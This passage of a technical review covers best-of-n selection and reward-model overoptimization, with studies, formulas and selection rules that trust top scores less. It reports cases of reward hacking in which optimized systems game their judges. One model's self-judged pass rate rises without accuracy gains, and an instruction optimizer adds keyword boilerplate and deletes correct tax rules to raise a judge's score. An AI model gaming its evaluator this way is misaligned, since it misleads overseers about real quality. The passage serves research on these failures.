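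It does need labels. The spread of the highest scores requires none, but it identified the right case only 36% of the time, which is worse than guessing. Where no program can check the answers, people would have to judge the top few responses to each prompt and a random sample of the rest. The result would apply only to that judge, task and answering model, and only up to the number of responses collected.

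### Whether more sampling must eventually hurt

Goodhart's law can suggest that quality must fall if the system draws enough candidates, and some experiments fit that picture. In *Best-of-Tails*, Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026) ran best-of-n up to n = 1,024 with reward models of 1.4 to 8 billion parameters. On school mathematics, competition mathematics and multiple-choice questions, accuracy typically rose and then fell while the judge's score kept rising. The same happened on a set of general instructions, where another reward model supplied the reference scores. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports that, in models that turn images and instructions into actions, selection increasingly favours candidates whose scores are too high as n grows.

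Hsu and colleagues also found that the judge's scores were light-tailed on some prompts and heavy-tailed on others. They use "heavy tail" to mean that many candidates score close to the judge's maximum, so this finding is not evidence that the judge's errors are heavy-tailed in the sense used in the theorems above.

Yano and colleagues, by contrast, used reward models that ranked near the top of a 2025 benchmark. For each of the four with full published figures, average accuracy was 3 to 6 points higher at n = 8,192 than at n = 32. Accuracy still fell on some problems. With one of the four models, it fell from 16% to 5% on the problems prone to decline, though this is partly because the subset was defined that way. Better reward models may explain why Yano and colleagues saw a rise where Hsu and colleagues saw a fall, but nobody has tested the two sets of judges on the same answers.

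A decline does occur for some judges and prompts, but it isn't inevitable. It requires a response curve that falls near the top, and most of the curves Gui and colleagues measured did not clearly do so. No finite experiment can rule out a decline at some larger n, but that matters little to a developer who will never draw that many candidates. More often, the extra samples just waste computation. On GSM8K with the question shown, the best n was between 12 and 24 for all four reward models, and drawing 256 answers changed accuracy by less than a point.

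## How overoptimization has been measured as n grows

Overoptimization occurs when more selection raises the judge's score while true quality falls. To find where it begins, researchers must measure the winners' true quality at many values of n, which at large n requires far more labels than people can supply. The best-known measurements therefore use a large reward model in place of people.

### Early signs of a decline

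*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) reports an early measurement that used human judgments. Researchers trained models to write summaries that a reward model would score highly, varied how hard they optimized, and asked labellers to compare the results with the dataset's own summaries. Light optimization improved the summaries. With heavier optimization, labellers preferred the summaries less often than the reward model predicted, and eventually its scores were negatively correlated with their preferences. These models were trained by reinforcement learning, which changes the model that writes the summaries, so the result doesn't carry over directly to best-of-n.

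Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, found that the accuracy of best-of-n itself can fall as n grows. They sampled 100 solutions to each training problem in GSM8K, marked them right or wrong by their final answers, and trained a 6-billion-parameter judge to predict the marks. On test problems, accuracy rose until the judge was choosing among 400 solutions per problem, then started to fall. They attributed this to longer searches being more likely to turn up a wrong solution that the judge scores highly.

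Cobbe and colleagues checked outputs against the correct answer rather than another model's ratings. But their judge dates from 2021, and they didn't look for a formula that would predict the n at which accuracy starts to fall with another judge. Yano and colleagues found that with newer reward models, accuracy kept rising with n in some settings and levelled off or fell in others.

### A reward model in place of people

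In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured overoptimization by treating the scores of a 6-billion-parameter reward model, which OpenAI had trained on human preferences, as the truth. They used this reference model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the higher-scoring answer as preferred. They held back a tenth of these comparisons for testing and used the rest to train judges of between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. Each judge then picked the best of n answers written by a 1.2-billion-parameter model, and the reference model scored the winners.

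The judge is an imperfect approximation of the reference model, much as an ordinary reward model is an imperfect approximation of the human preferences it learned from. But the reference model can score a million answers, far more than human raters practically could.

One batch of scored answers also serves for every n up to the size of the batch, as OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* explains. Suppose there are N answers to a prompt, ranked by the judge from worst to best. The answer at rank k wins in every group of n that consists of itself and n − 1 lower-ranked answers, so its weight is

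C(k − 1, n − 1) / C(N, n),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. With four answers and n = 2, there are six possible pairs, and the answers at ranks 2, 3 and 4 win one, two and three of them. The weighted average of the reference scores is an unbiased estimate of the winner's true quality, and it is less noisy than running best-of-n again and again.

In one example of the data from the paper's appendix, the question was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" and the judge had 12 million parameters.

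| Candidates (n) | Winning answer | Judge's score | Reference score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A ramble about mussels | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 30 | Something used for stirring liquid | 0.65 | −0.15 |
| 100 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The judge's score for the selected output never falls as candidates are added. Its reference score fluctuates on any single question, and a smooth curve appears only after averaging over many questions.

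### How far selection moves the outputs

Gao and colleagues plotted their results against the KL divergence between the winners and ordinary outputs, instead of against n. If P is the distribution of winners and Q the distribution of random candidates,

KL = average over winners of log( P(output) / Q(output) ).

The KL divergence is zero when selection doesn't change the distribution of outputs. It is measured in nats because the logarithm is natural. If a system keeps sampling until an output falls in some set, the KL divergence is minus the logarithm of the chance that a random output falls in that set. Accepting only the top 1% of outputs therefore gives a KL divergence of log 100, or about 4.6 nats.

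Best-of-n does roughly this with the top 1/n of outputs, so one would guess log n. The exact figure follows from the winner's percentile u, which has density n × u^(n−1), compared with a density of 1 for a random candidate:

KL = ∫₀¹ n u^(n−1) × log( n u^(n−1) ) du = log n + (n − 1) × (average of log u over winners).

That average is −1/n, which gives

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

The KL divergence of best-of-n sampling from the original model, usually calculated as log n − (n − 1)/n, is 0.64 nats for n = 4, 3.17 for n = 64 and 5.91 for n = 1,000. Reaching 10 nats takes about 60,000 candidates.

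*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that the formula for KL divergence, which researchers had treated as exact for years, is only an upper bound. Its counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. Selection can at most double the better output's probability, from 1/2 to 1, so the KL divergence never exceeds log 2, or about 0.69, while the value given by the formula grows without limit as n increases.

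The derivation above goes wrong here because it treats every percentile as a different output. A likely output covers a range of percentiles, and moving the winner within that range doesn't change the output. If no single output has a probability above δ, the formula is too high by at most 2n(n − 1)δ. For n = 1,000, the error is below 0.01 nats if δ is under about 5 in a billion, which is easy to satisfy with paragraph-length answers. For a prompt like "What is the capital of France?", Beirami and colleagues found the formula quite inaccurate when n was about 20.

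The correction doesn't change the quality that Gao and colleagues measured at each n. They computed the KL divergence from n with the formula, so for best-of-n it is just another way of writing n. Comparisons with methods whose KL divergence was measured directly become less reliable. Those comparisons were already doubtful, since Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement.

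### The 2022 curve

Let d be the square root of the KL divergence. Gao and colleagues found that the average reference score of the winners followed

R(d) = d(α − βd),

where R is measured from the average unselected answer and α and β are constants fitted for each judge. They settled on this form using data up to n = 1,000 and only then ran an experiment up to n = 60,000, which it predicted well. A prediction made in advance is much better evidence than a good fit, since a flexible enough curve will fit anything.

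The square root fits the normal model used earlier. The highest of n normal draws grows roughly as √(2 log n), and the KL divergence grows roughly as log n, so the winner's score is roughly linear in d. The term βd² is the departure from linearity.

To find the peak, set the derivative of αd − βd² to zero. This gives α − 2βd = 0, so

d = α / (2β),

and the score there is α²/(4β). Suppose α = 1 and β = 0.25 (illustrative values, not fitted ones). The peak is then at d = 2, a KL divergence of 4. Solving log n − (n − 1)/n = 4 gives n ≈ 147.

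| Candidates (n) | d | Gain in true quality, R |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 64 | 1.78 | 0.99 |
| 147 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

The best n is very sensitive to the coefficients, because n grows exponentially with d². Lowering β from 0.25 to 0.20 moves the peak from 147 candidates to about 1,400, and raising it to 0.30 moves the peak to about 43. But the curve is flat near the peak. With the original coefficients, a developer who draws 1,000 candidates instead of 147 loses under 5% of the gain, though this uses nearly seven times as much compute.

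### What α and β stand for

Gao and colleagues tie the two coefficients to the types of Goodhart effect described earlier, and they interpret α as reflecting the regressional effect. When the judge's score is quality plus independent normal noise, the winner's expected quality is a fixed fraction k of its score, so both rise linearly with d, but quality has the shallower slope. The difference between the slopes is the share of the judge's score that comes from selecting on noise.

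Noise of this kind cannot produce a decline, because a fixed positive fraction of a rising score also rises. Gao and colleagues prove that the same holds, to a close approximation, for normally distributed quality and any independent noise confined to a narrow enough range. Their curves do turn down, so either the noise breaks these assumptions or something else causes the decline. They think the cause is mostly extremal Goodhart, meaning that heavy selection finds answers unlike those the judge was trained on, and they attribute most of β to it. For example, a judge trained on data in which longer answers were better may keep rewarding length past the point where it helps.

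This reading is plausible, but the curve alone can't establish it. Kwa and colleagues prove that independent noise with heavy tails also makes quality rise and then fall, so some of β could come from such noise. The reading of α assumes that the judge's score is a straight line in d, but Gao and colleagues report that a straight line did not fit those scores well.

The formula also can't hold for arbitrarily large n. With the illustrative coefficients, the gain returns to zero at d = 4, which takes about 24 million candidates, far more than anyone has tested. Beyond that point, under the formula, the winners are worse than random answers by a growing margin.

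### Bigger judges and more data

With the amount of training data fixed, α and β changed smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the judge's number of parameters. β fell as judges grew, so larger judges could choose among more samples before true quality began to drop, and the outputs they chose were better.

More training data also helped, though less regularly. Below about 2,000 comparisons, judges of every size were barely better than chance. Above that, all of them improved, the larger ones generally faster. Training on four times as many comparisons helped substantially, but going through the same comparisons four times made no difference. Gao and colleagues suspected that two judges with the same error on held-out comparisons would hold up equally well under selection, regardless of how they reached that error, but found only weak evidence for this. If it were true, testing a judge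 on random pairs would predict its behaviour under selection. The earlier examples of flaws confined to the top 1% of scores give reason to doubt that this holds in general.

The size of the model that wrote the answers mattered less. A 6-billion-parameter model started from better answers and gained less from selection than a 1.2-billion-parameter one, but quality peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both, and the gap between the judge's score and the reference score was also almost the same. The larger model therefore did not exploit the judge's weaknesses noticeably sooner, though two sizes are too few to rule out that more capable models sometimes do.

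### How training data limits the gain

Gao and colleagues found no law for the effect of training data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. If M is the number of comparisons used to train the judge and K is the KL divergence allowed, the best achievable gain in true quality grows as

√( min( K, log M ) ).

More selection helps until K reaches about log M. After that, only more comparisons help, and they help very slowly.

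The proof of the law uses a simplified model with a large set of possible responses. Their true qualities are independent normal draws with standard deviation σ, and a fraction p of the responses is relevant to any given prompt. The proof that no method can do better has two parts.

The gain from selection is at most K/t + tσ²/2 for any positive t. Choosing t = √(2K)/σ minimizes this bound, giving σ√(2K). Best-of-n with a perfect judge comes close to the bound. With σ = 1 and n = 64, the bound is 2.52 and the expected maximum of 64 normal draws is 2.34.

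The second part concerns data. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, of which about 2pM are relevant to the prompt. The comparisons give no information about any other response, so its expected quality is the average. No method can do better than picking the truly best of the relevant responses that were compared, which gives a limit of σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)).

To show that the law can be attained, Aouad and colleagues compare every pair in a fixed set of responses. Ranking about 775 responses this way takes 300,000 comparisons. The resulting guarantee has log(p√(2M)) in place of log(1 + 2pM), and when both are large the two limits differ by a factor of at most about 1.4. This determines the size of the gain fairly well but not the best n, because a modest uncertainty in K is a huge one in n and nobody knows p for a real judge.

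The experiment follows the 2022 design with newer models. The reference model has 70 billion parameters, and the judges have 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. Aouad and colleagues sampled 600 responses to each of 1,000 user prompts and paired them off, giving 300,000 comparisons. They trained judges on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and tested them on 128 new prompts with 8,192 responses each. The reference model scored these test responses, over a million in all, which would be impractical for human raters. For each judge, they recorded the highest average quality reached at any n they tried.

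For ten versions of the smallest judge, they fitted the peak as a constant plus a multiple of some function of M.

| Function of M | Share of variance explained (R²) |
|---|---|
| √(log M) | 0.992 |
| log M | 0.990 |
| √M | 0.803 |
| M | 0.571 |

The last two rows are clearly wrong. The first two are nearly tied because √(log M) runs only from 2.5 to 3.6 over this range, so a straight line in √(log M) is almost a straight line in log M. For the two larger judges, the statistical tests with clean labels favoured √(log M). With noisy labels and the smallest judge, log M fitted slightly better. The data firmly support gains that grow roughly with the logarithm of the amount of data, but the case for the square root rests more on the proof.

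The proof's assumptions don't closely match the experiment. In the model, a judge learns nothing from a comparison about responses outside it. Every response in the test was new, so such a judge would have gained nothing, and the fraction p has to represent everything a real judge learns that carries over to new responses. The reference scores also weren't quite normally distributed, and were skewed towards low values on all four prompts that Aouad and colleagues examined. The law still fits, which suggests that it doesn't depend on these details, or perhaps that many slowly rising functions would fit ten points.

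As M grew, each additional 300 comparisons came with a new prompt, so the smallest judge's data covered two prompts and the largest judge's covered a thousand. The experiment therefore can't separate the benefit of more comparisons from the benefit of more varied prompts, and a developer who collected 300,000 comparisons on a handful of prompts might not get the same result.

### How the two laws fit together

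Gao and colleagues follow one judge as n grows and get a curve with a peak. Aouad and colleagues measure how the peak's height changes when judges are trained on more data. If both laws are right, that height, α²/(4β), should rise with the number of training comparisons, M, roughly as √(log M) plus a constant. Gao and colleagues' judges barely worked when trained on fewer than 2,000 comparisons, while Aouad and colleagues' fit starts at 600, probably because the newer judges began as much better language models.

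They also differ in that the 2022 formula turns down after its peak, whereas the minimum of K and log M levels off. In the 2026 proof, the judge's score for each response is its expected quality given all the comparisons, which is the adjusted score that Smith and Winkler recommended. Selecting harder on such a score never lowers expected quality, but the gains stop once the score has no more information to select on. Aouad and colleagues accept that real judges can get worse with more selection, but their law describes how much a given amount of data can support, not how badly a particular judge will fail under too much selection.

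The newer law implies that a judge trained on more comparisons can usefully choose among more candidates, but it doesn't give a specific value for n. To find that value, a developer still has to measure the curve for the judge in question.

### People and prompted judges

Neither law has been tested with people supplying the reference labels. Gao and colleagues name this as their main limitation, since labels can differ from what people want, and they add that reward models may share errors. In the riddle, for example, the reference model gave the pothole 0.55 and the sponge, the right answer, 0.48, so the experiment recorded an improvement when the judge moved from the sponge to the pothole. The curve doesn't show mistakes that the judge and the reference model share, so the decline could begin earlier with human labels.

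Aouad and colleagues tested noisy labels in a version where 33.6% of the comparisons were reversed at random, and the law still explained about 95% or more of the variance. Unlike random reversals, a consistent difference between the reference model and people, such as a preference for long answers, does not average out with enough data. Aouad and colleagues leave human preferences to future work.

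Both studies also trained their judges on comparisons made by the reference model. An ordinary LLM with grading instructions has had no such training, so M has no obvious value for it, and neither law predicts where its peak should be. Zhang and colleagues got gains from best-of-n with prompted judges, but those gains don't show where the peak is either, because another language model graded the results there too.

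The same n can produce less selection with a prompted judge because its scores can tie. Suppose the judge gives its top score to a quarter of all candidates and the system picks among those at random. The KL divergence then can't exceed log 4, or 1.39 nats, however many candidates the system draws. A judge without ties would reach about that level with 10 candidates. A judge with as many ties as the one in Landesberg's main study may show no overoptimization at n = 1,000 because candidates beyond the first few add almost no further selection.

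## When selected outputs feed the next round

If a developer uses a winning output only once, the judge's errors affect only that use, but many systems use winners again. In rejection-sampling fine-tuning, the outputs that pass become training data, a practice that *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes as standard for LLM agents. In a self-improvement loop, a system proposes changes to its own instructions or code, keeps a change that scores better, and compares later proposals with that new baseline. The effect over several rounds depends heavily on whether the judge repeats its errors.

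### Two rounds with the same error rate

Suppose half of a model's outputs are good, and the judge passes 90% of the good ones and 30% of the bad ones. The developer trains the model on whatever passes, and the model then produces good and bad outputs in the same proportions as its training data.

A judge can pass 30% of bad outputs in two ways. With fresh noise, every bad output has a 30% chance of passing each time the judge scores it. With a stable bias, the judge always passes one kind of bad output, such as answers with invented citations, and rejects every other kind. In this example, those answers make up 30% of the bad outputs at the start.

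| | Good outputs, fresh noise | Good outputs, stable bias | Agreement on random outputs, fresh noise | Agreement on random outputs, stable bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 50% | 80% | 80% |
| After round 1 | 75% | 75% | 85% | 68% |
| After round 2 | 90% | 73% | 88% | 66% |

In round 1, 45 good and 15 bad outputs out of 100 pass, whether the judge's errors come from fresh noise or a stable bias. In round 2, only 30% of the remaining bad outputs pass if the errors are fresh noise. With the stable bias, they all pass because they all have invented citations. The share of bad outputs then grows each round, because the judge rejects a tenth of the good outputs and none of the bad ones, and by round 12 most outputs are bad.

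Both judges score 80% on an agreement test before training. Scoring the accepted outputs again would distinguish the judges, since the one with fresh noise would pass only 30% of its accepted bad outputs a second time, while the one with the stable bias would pass all of them. But the developer would need reference labels to know which outputs were bad, and the stable bias never causes disagreement between the judge's own scores.

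Gupta and Joshi (2026) reviewed 58 studies of automatic checkers in reinforcement learning in *Checking the Checkers* and concluded that the structure of the errors matters more than their rate. In one study, a model improved from 5% to 72% on MATH-500 even with the rewards reversed on 40% of questions, compared with 76% when the rewards were correct. In another, a checker always accepted answers containing the word "python", and accuracy ended at 0.6% instead of 85.6%. Random errors can still be harmful, and Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% of its rewards were wrong.

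### Where repeated filtering leads

Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, worked out the long-run result for linear regression. Their judge has its own estimate of the truth and accepts data points close enough to what that estimate predicts. They prove that a model retrained repeatedly on accepted data, with ever larger samples, converges to the judge's estimate. A stricter judge makes the model converge faster, but to the same estimate.

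For example, suppose the truth is 0, the judge's estimate is 1 and the model starts at −2. If each round halves the model's distance from the judge's estimate, the model moves to −0.5, 0.25, 0.63 and 0.81. Its error falls from 2 to 0.25 in the first two rounds, then grows towards 1. A developer who measured only those two rounds would see only improvement.

A model retrained on its own selected outputs can still end up better than it started. Yi and colleagues trained an image generator on 500 handwritten digits, then retrained it 40 times, each time on the 10% of its own images that a judge rated most realistic. With a judge trained on 60,000 real images, the generator improved quickly and levelled off not far below one trained on all 60,000. With weaker judges, it levelled off earlier or got worse.

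### A model trained on its own verdicts

In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) measured a bias growing under training. Qwen3-4B answered school mathematics problems and judged its own answers without seeing the correct ones. Zhou then trained it to prefer the answers it had accepted over those it had rejected. After two rounds, the judge's pass rate on 1,319 test problems rose from 72% to 94%, while accuracy went from 21% to 20%. The original judge accepted 65% of the wrong answers the model gave before training and 91% of those it gave after the first round.

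When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead, the pass rate no longer rose faster than accuracy, so the judge's verdicts had caused the problem. Adding judges did not solve it, because a panel of three models from different families still passed 55% of the wrong answers, even though all three had to approve. Requiring the judge to write its own answer before comparing worked much better, cutting the false acceptance rate to 1.2% on a smaller sample. This method works only if the judge can solve the question and the answer can be matched exactly.

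To expose the bias, Zhou kept accuracy low by having the model answer without reasoning. In a test with reasoning, accuracy started at 84%, and the gap between pass rate and accuracy was only about 9 points after training.

Training can exploit a judge even if the judge has a high agreement rate at the start. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used one judge that agreed with a reference panel on 76% to 82% of verdicts about the starting model's outputs, and another that agreed on 92%. Training exploited both judges, though it exploited the more accurate one less.

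But stable errors don't always spread. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained small coding models against weak tests that accepted the same wrong programs every time. In the main experiment, the weak tests inflated the reward by 8.4 points, but the model ended only 0.2 points behind one trained on stronger tests. The share of falsely rewarded programs didn't grow over 400 training steps. One likely reason is that each error rewarded a particular wrong program on a particular task, so the model had no trick to reuse on other tasks.

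### Wrong outputs in filtered training data

Few studies measure how many wrong outputs a judge lets into fine-tuning data, and fewer measure how those outputs affect the trained model. *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest error rate. Experts labelled 1,302 attempts by AI agents at web tasks such as shopping or updating IT records, and LLM judges decided which attempts had succeeded. No judge was right about more than 69.8% of the attempts it accepted, so if a developer had fine-tuned a model on those attempts, at least 30% of the training data would have been failures. These judges are from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. Lù and colleagues did not train a model on the accepted attempts.

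In a more recent case, *From Procedures to Permissions* (2026), the judge GLM-5.2 kept 2,871 of 4,413 agent records as training data. It agreed with another model, GPT-6 Sol, on 91 of 100 records sampled before filtering. That agreement rate alone isn't enough to determine how much of the kept data is in dispute. The share would be roughly 14% if GLM-5.2 had passed all nine disputed records, and zero if it had rejected them all.

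Most studies of the effect on the trained model insert the errors deliberately or filter by known answers. In *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning*, Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026) used a program to put mistakes into worked solutions and trained a 1-billion-parameter model on them. They counted a problem as solved if either of two attempts was right. Accuracy fell from 44% with no corrupted solutions to 14% when all were corrupted. Reinforcement learning with correct rewards then brought it to about 60% at every level of corruption. Bad training data may therefore do most of its lasting damage where no reliable check comes later. Mistakes that get past a judge tend to be hard to spot, and the inserted ones weren't chosen for that.

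The benefit of keeping only outputs with correct answers varies widely. In *Incentivizing Strong Reasoning from Weak Supervision* (2025), a 14-billion-parameter model scored 53.5% after training on only correct solutions, 50.0% after training on all solutions, and 50.3% after training on only incorrect ones. *Reasoning Towards Fairness* (2025) found that training on only incorrect examples sharply lowered performance on a test of social bias. In *C-ing Clearly* (2025), about 40% of the unfiltered examples didn't match the known answer. Removing them raised the F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) by 5.5 points with one method of generating the data, but by only 0.4 with another.

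This may be partly because a failed attempt can contain mostly sound work. *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning* examined 20 attempts by hand and found that at most 24% of the steps in the failed ones were mistakes.

### Keeping a change because it scored better

Self-improvement loops often measure changes on a small set of questions, so luck affects the result even when the marking is perfect. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) had Qwen models rewrite their own instructions. In each of up to 20 rounds, a model proposed four rewrites, and the loop kept the best one if it beat the current instruction on the questions used for selection. Hu and Tang then measured the results on 600 held-out questions.

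Their formula applies the one-round overstatement to changes measured against a baseline. Let the true effects of n proposals have standard deviation s. Each measured effect has its own error, with standard deviation e, plus an error c that all the proposals share because they face the same baseline. On average, the best measured change overstates its true gain by

(1 − k) × √(s² + e²) × M(n) + E(c),

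where k = s²/(s² + e²) and M(n) is the expected maximum of n standard normal draws, or 1.03 for four. On fresh questions, E(c) is zero. If s and e are both 7 percentage points, the overstatement is 5.1 points. Using 16 times as many questions cuts e to a quarter and the overstatement to 0.4 points.

The formula covers the best proposal whether or not the loop keeps it. Keeping only apparent improvements makes the bias worse when most proposals are harmful. Suppose a change lowers performance by one standard error. It looks like an improvement only if luck adds more than one standard error to its measured score, which happens 16% of the time. In those cases luck adds 1.53 standard errors on average, so the loop records a gain of 0.53 when performance actually fell by 1. This average overestimate would be 0.80 for an accepted change that does nothing and 2.37 for one that lowers performance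 by two standard errors.

Harmful proposals were common in the experiments. After the first rewrite of a one-sentence instruction, only 4% to 39% of rewrites improved on the baseline, depending on the model and task.

A baseline whose score is inflated by luck can then block real gains. Suppose the current instruction scores 10 points above its true accuracy on the selection questions. If the loop reuses those questions, a rewrite that is truly 5 points better will look 5 points worse unless its score is also inflated. Hu and Tang call this possible mechanism lock-in. Scoring both instructions on new questions would remove the baseline's advantage. With 16 questions, changes accepted against an already selected baseline overstated their gains by 5.2 points, compared with 9.7 predicted for fresh questions, as expected if the changes had to beat an inflated baseline score.

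It is less clear that lock-in did much harm. Among late proposals, 14% had held-out gains of under 1.8 points, too small to distinguish from zero, and very few had larger gains. Drawing new questions every round didn't raise the final gain in the one setting where Hu and Tang tried it.

In their pre-registered study, the loop ran eight times in each of four settings. With 16 selection questions, the final instruction scored 13 to 20 points higher on those questions than on held-out ones. With 256, the difference was 1 to 5 points. On Banking77, a set of bank customers' messages to classify, accuracy in the 16-question loops rose by an average of 12.5 points on the selection questions but fell by 0.6 points on held-out ones.

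Stricter acceptance rules didn't improve complete runs. One rule chose a rewrite on half the questions and kept it only if it also won on the other half. With 16 questions, it ended 1.6 points below the simple rule on average. A Bayesian rule calibrated on pilot runs ended 2.1 points below. Neither difference was statistically significant. Requiring a significant test result reduced held-out gain by 7 and 12 points for the two models tested on TREC, a question-classification task, because 16 questions rarely provide enough evidence to accept even a real improvement.

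Hu and Tang audited the reported gain by scoring the original and latest instructions on 64 questions that the loop had never used. For loops with 16 selection questions, the audit removed the average bias and cut the typical error from 15.5 to 5.7 points. It added about a tenth to the scoring needed for proposals.

### When the loop learns the judge's taste

Testing on new questions can show that a high score was luck, but it won't reveal a judge's bias if the same judge marks the answers. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes loops that rewrote the instructions of agents reviewing contracts. One judge compared an agent's reasons with a human reviewer's and weighted certain keywords heavily. The optimizer, another LLM, changed the agent's instructions so that every explanation opened with boilerplate containing those keywords. The pass rate for reasoning rose from 23.1%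 to 80.0%, but the agent became no more precise at finding defects. The same judge would presumably have rewarded the same boilerplate on new contracts.

A stable error in the reference labels can do similar damage. In another of Wahi's loops, a data-processing bug had marked a contract as compliant even though it lacked required tax clauses. When the agent correctly flagged the omission, the judge counted this as a mistake, and the optimizer deleted the tax rules from the agent's instructions.

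Wahi concludes that optimization exploits evaluator error instead of averaging it out. That fits the keyword case well, and it can also apply to noise when a loop keeps reusing the same questions. In Hu and Tang's 16-question loops, the baseline's excess score grew from 7.6 points in the first three rounds to 13.6 after round 10. Wahi's evidence is weaker because it comes from single runs on sets of 9 to 100 cases, with one family of models.

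Tuning the judge can also produce a winner's curse. Wahi's code-quality judge matched the reference scores 80% of the time on the 15 code directories used to tune its prompt, but only 51.9% of the time on all 54. Some of that drop may come from the reference scores, because engineers scored the 15 directories and a model scored the other 39.

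## Selection rules that trust the top score less

Shrinking a judge's scores gives a better estimate of the winner's quality, but it usually leaves the same winner. Several other rules change which candidate the system returns. Each relies on a different assumption about where the judge goes wrong. Some work well only if a developer has reference labels to tune them.

### Hedging against the top score

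One alternative, soft best-of-n, draws n candidates and picks one at random, favouring high scores. Each candidate's probability is proportional to e^(λ × score). At λ = 0 all candidates are equally likely, and as λ grows the rule approaches plain best-of-n. With λ = 10, a candidate that scores 0.9 is about 2.7 times as likely to be picked as one that scores 0.8.

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) studies this rule and introduces another, Best-of-Poisson. It draws one candidate plus a random number of others, set by a Poisson distribution with mean μ, and always picks the one with the highest score. When scores are spread evenly, Best-of-Poisson comes within 0.007 nats of the best possible trade-off between the judge's average score and KL divergence. Plain best-of-n already comes within about 0.03 nats, so the improvement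 is small. The optimum is also defined by the judge's score, which may be unreliable. The practical advantage of Best-of-Poisson is that μ can take any positive value, while n has to be a whole number.

Both rules need a good setting. To find one, Khalaf and colleagues' HedgeTune procedure uses outputs that have both a judge score and a reference score. It converts the judge's scores to percentiles and looks for the point where slightly stronger selection no longer changes average true quality. For plain best-of-n with response curve Q(u), that is the n for which

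∫₀¹ Q(u) × (1 + n log u) × u^(n−1) du = 0.

The left-hand side is the derivative of V(n), the winner's expected quality. For soft best-of-n, the best λ makes score and quality uncorrelated within a batch when each candidate is weighted by its chance of winning.

HedgeTune looks for a single turning point in average true quality as selection gets stronger, but there can be more than one. It does so because of a theorem in the same paper, which states that if quality is bounded, its average under best-of-n, Best-of-Poisson and similar rules either moves in one direction or turns exactly once. Suppose, however, that outputs are worthless below the 50th percentile and between percentiles 99 and 99.99, and perfect everywhere else. Best-of-n then has an average quality of 0.93 with 6 candidates, 0.05 with about 460, and 0.63 with 10,000. The theorem's proof counts the sign changes of a function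 that depends on n, but the result it relies on applies only to a fixed function. Gui and colleagues proved that average quality under best-of-n does turn at most once when the response curve itself turns at most once. A developer can avoid the problem by computing average quality at every setting instead of stopping at the first solution.

Khalaf and colleagues first tested hedging on a judge with a built-in flaw. They generated 60,000 responses to one prompt and set the judge's score equal to true quality, except at the top, where higher scores meant lower quality. With the flaw in the top 5%, tuned soft best-of-n gave about 10% higher quality than plain best-of-n once n reached about 50.

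A second experiment used trained judges with 44 million parameters. A larger reward model supplied the reference scores for 800 prompts with 12,600 responses each. When quality rose and then fell under plain best-of-n, tuning any one of n, λ or μ prevented the fall. Some judges' scores conflicted with the reference scores throughout, and for those judges the best λ was zero, which ignores the judge's scores.

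That experiment had about ten million reference scores, far more than people could supply. Khalaf and colleagues suggest getting reference scores from a stronger LLM judge or a more expensive reward model instead. HedgeTune would then protect against the cheaper judge's errors, unless the model supplying the scores shares them.

### Limiting how much a high score can count

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, replace the exponential with a straight line. Their rule scores one batch of candidates to set a cutoff c. It then goes through a second batch and accepts each candidate with probability

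(score − c) / (highest possible score − c),

or zero if the score is below c. The system returns the first candidate it accepts, or one extra random draw if it accepts none. A lower cutoff makes the rule more cautious.

The argument for this rule depends on coverage, which measures how readily the model already produces the outputs one would ideally want. Coverage is the average, over ideal outputs, of

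C = (probability under the ideal policy) / (probability under the model).

If the ideal is always to give one particular answer, and the model writes it 1% of the time, C is 100. A larger C therefore means worse coverage. Let ε be the judge's root-mean-square error on random outputs, with quality on a scale from 0 to 1. Leaving out constants and logarithms, Huang and colleagues prove that best-of-n falls short of the ideal by at most

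C/n + ε√n.

The first term shrinks as the batch becomes more likely to contain a good answer. The second grows because selection can concentrate the judge's errors. For example, a judge with ε = 0.01 could be exactly right on 99% of outputs and wrong by 0.1 on the top 1%. When it picks the best of 100 candidates, the winner comes from that top 1% in 63% of cases.

At the best n, the shortfall is of order (Cε²)^(1/3), compared with √(Cε²) for the linear rule. With C = 100 and ε = 0.01, these are 0.22 and 0.10, ignoring constant factors. Huang and colleagues also prove that, in the worst case, no rule can improve on the linear rule's shortfall by more than a constant factor. The linear rule requires more samples, of order 1,000 instead of about 460 in this example.

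Best-of-n does badly in this analysis because a large n helps find good answers but also multiplies the probability of a highly scored answer by up to n. The linear rule's cutoff limits that multiplication, and drawing more samples doesn't change the limit. Best-of-n matches the linear rule if coverage is good in a stronger sense, meaning that no answer is more than a moderate number of times as likely under the ideal policy as under the model.

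The table compares the rules on the earlier example of a flawed judge, where quality equals percentile except that the top 1% of candidates are worthless. It gives the best setting for each rule, using percentiles as scores.

| Rule | Best setting | Mean quality |
|---|---|---|
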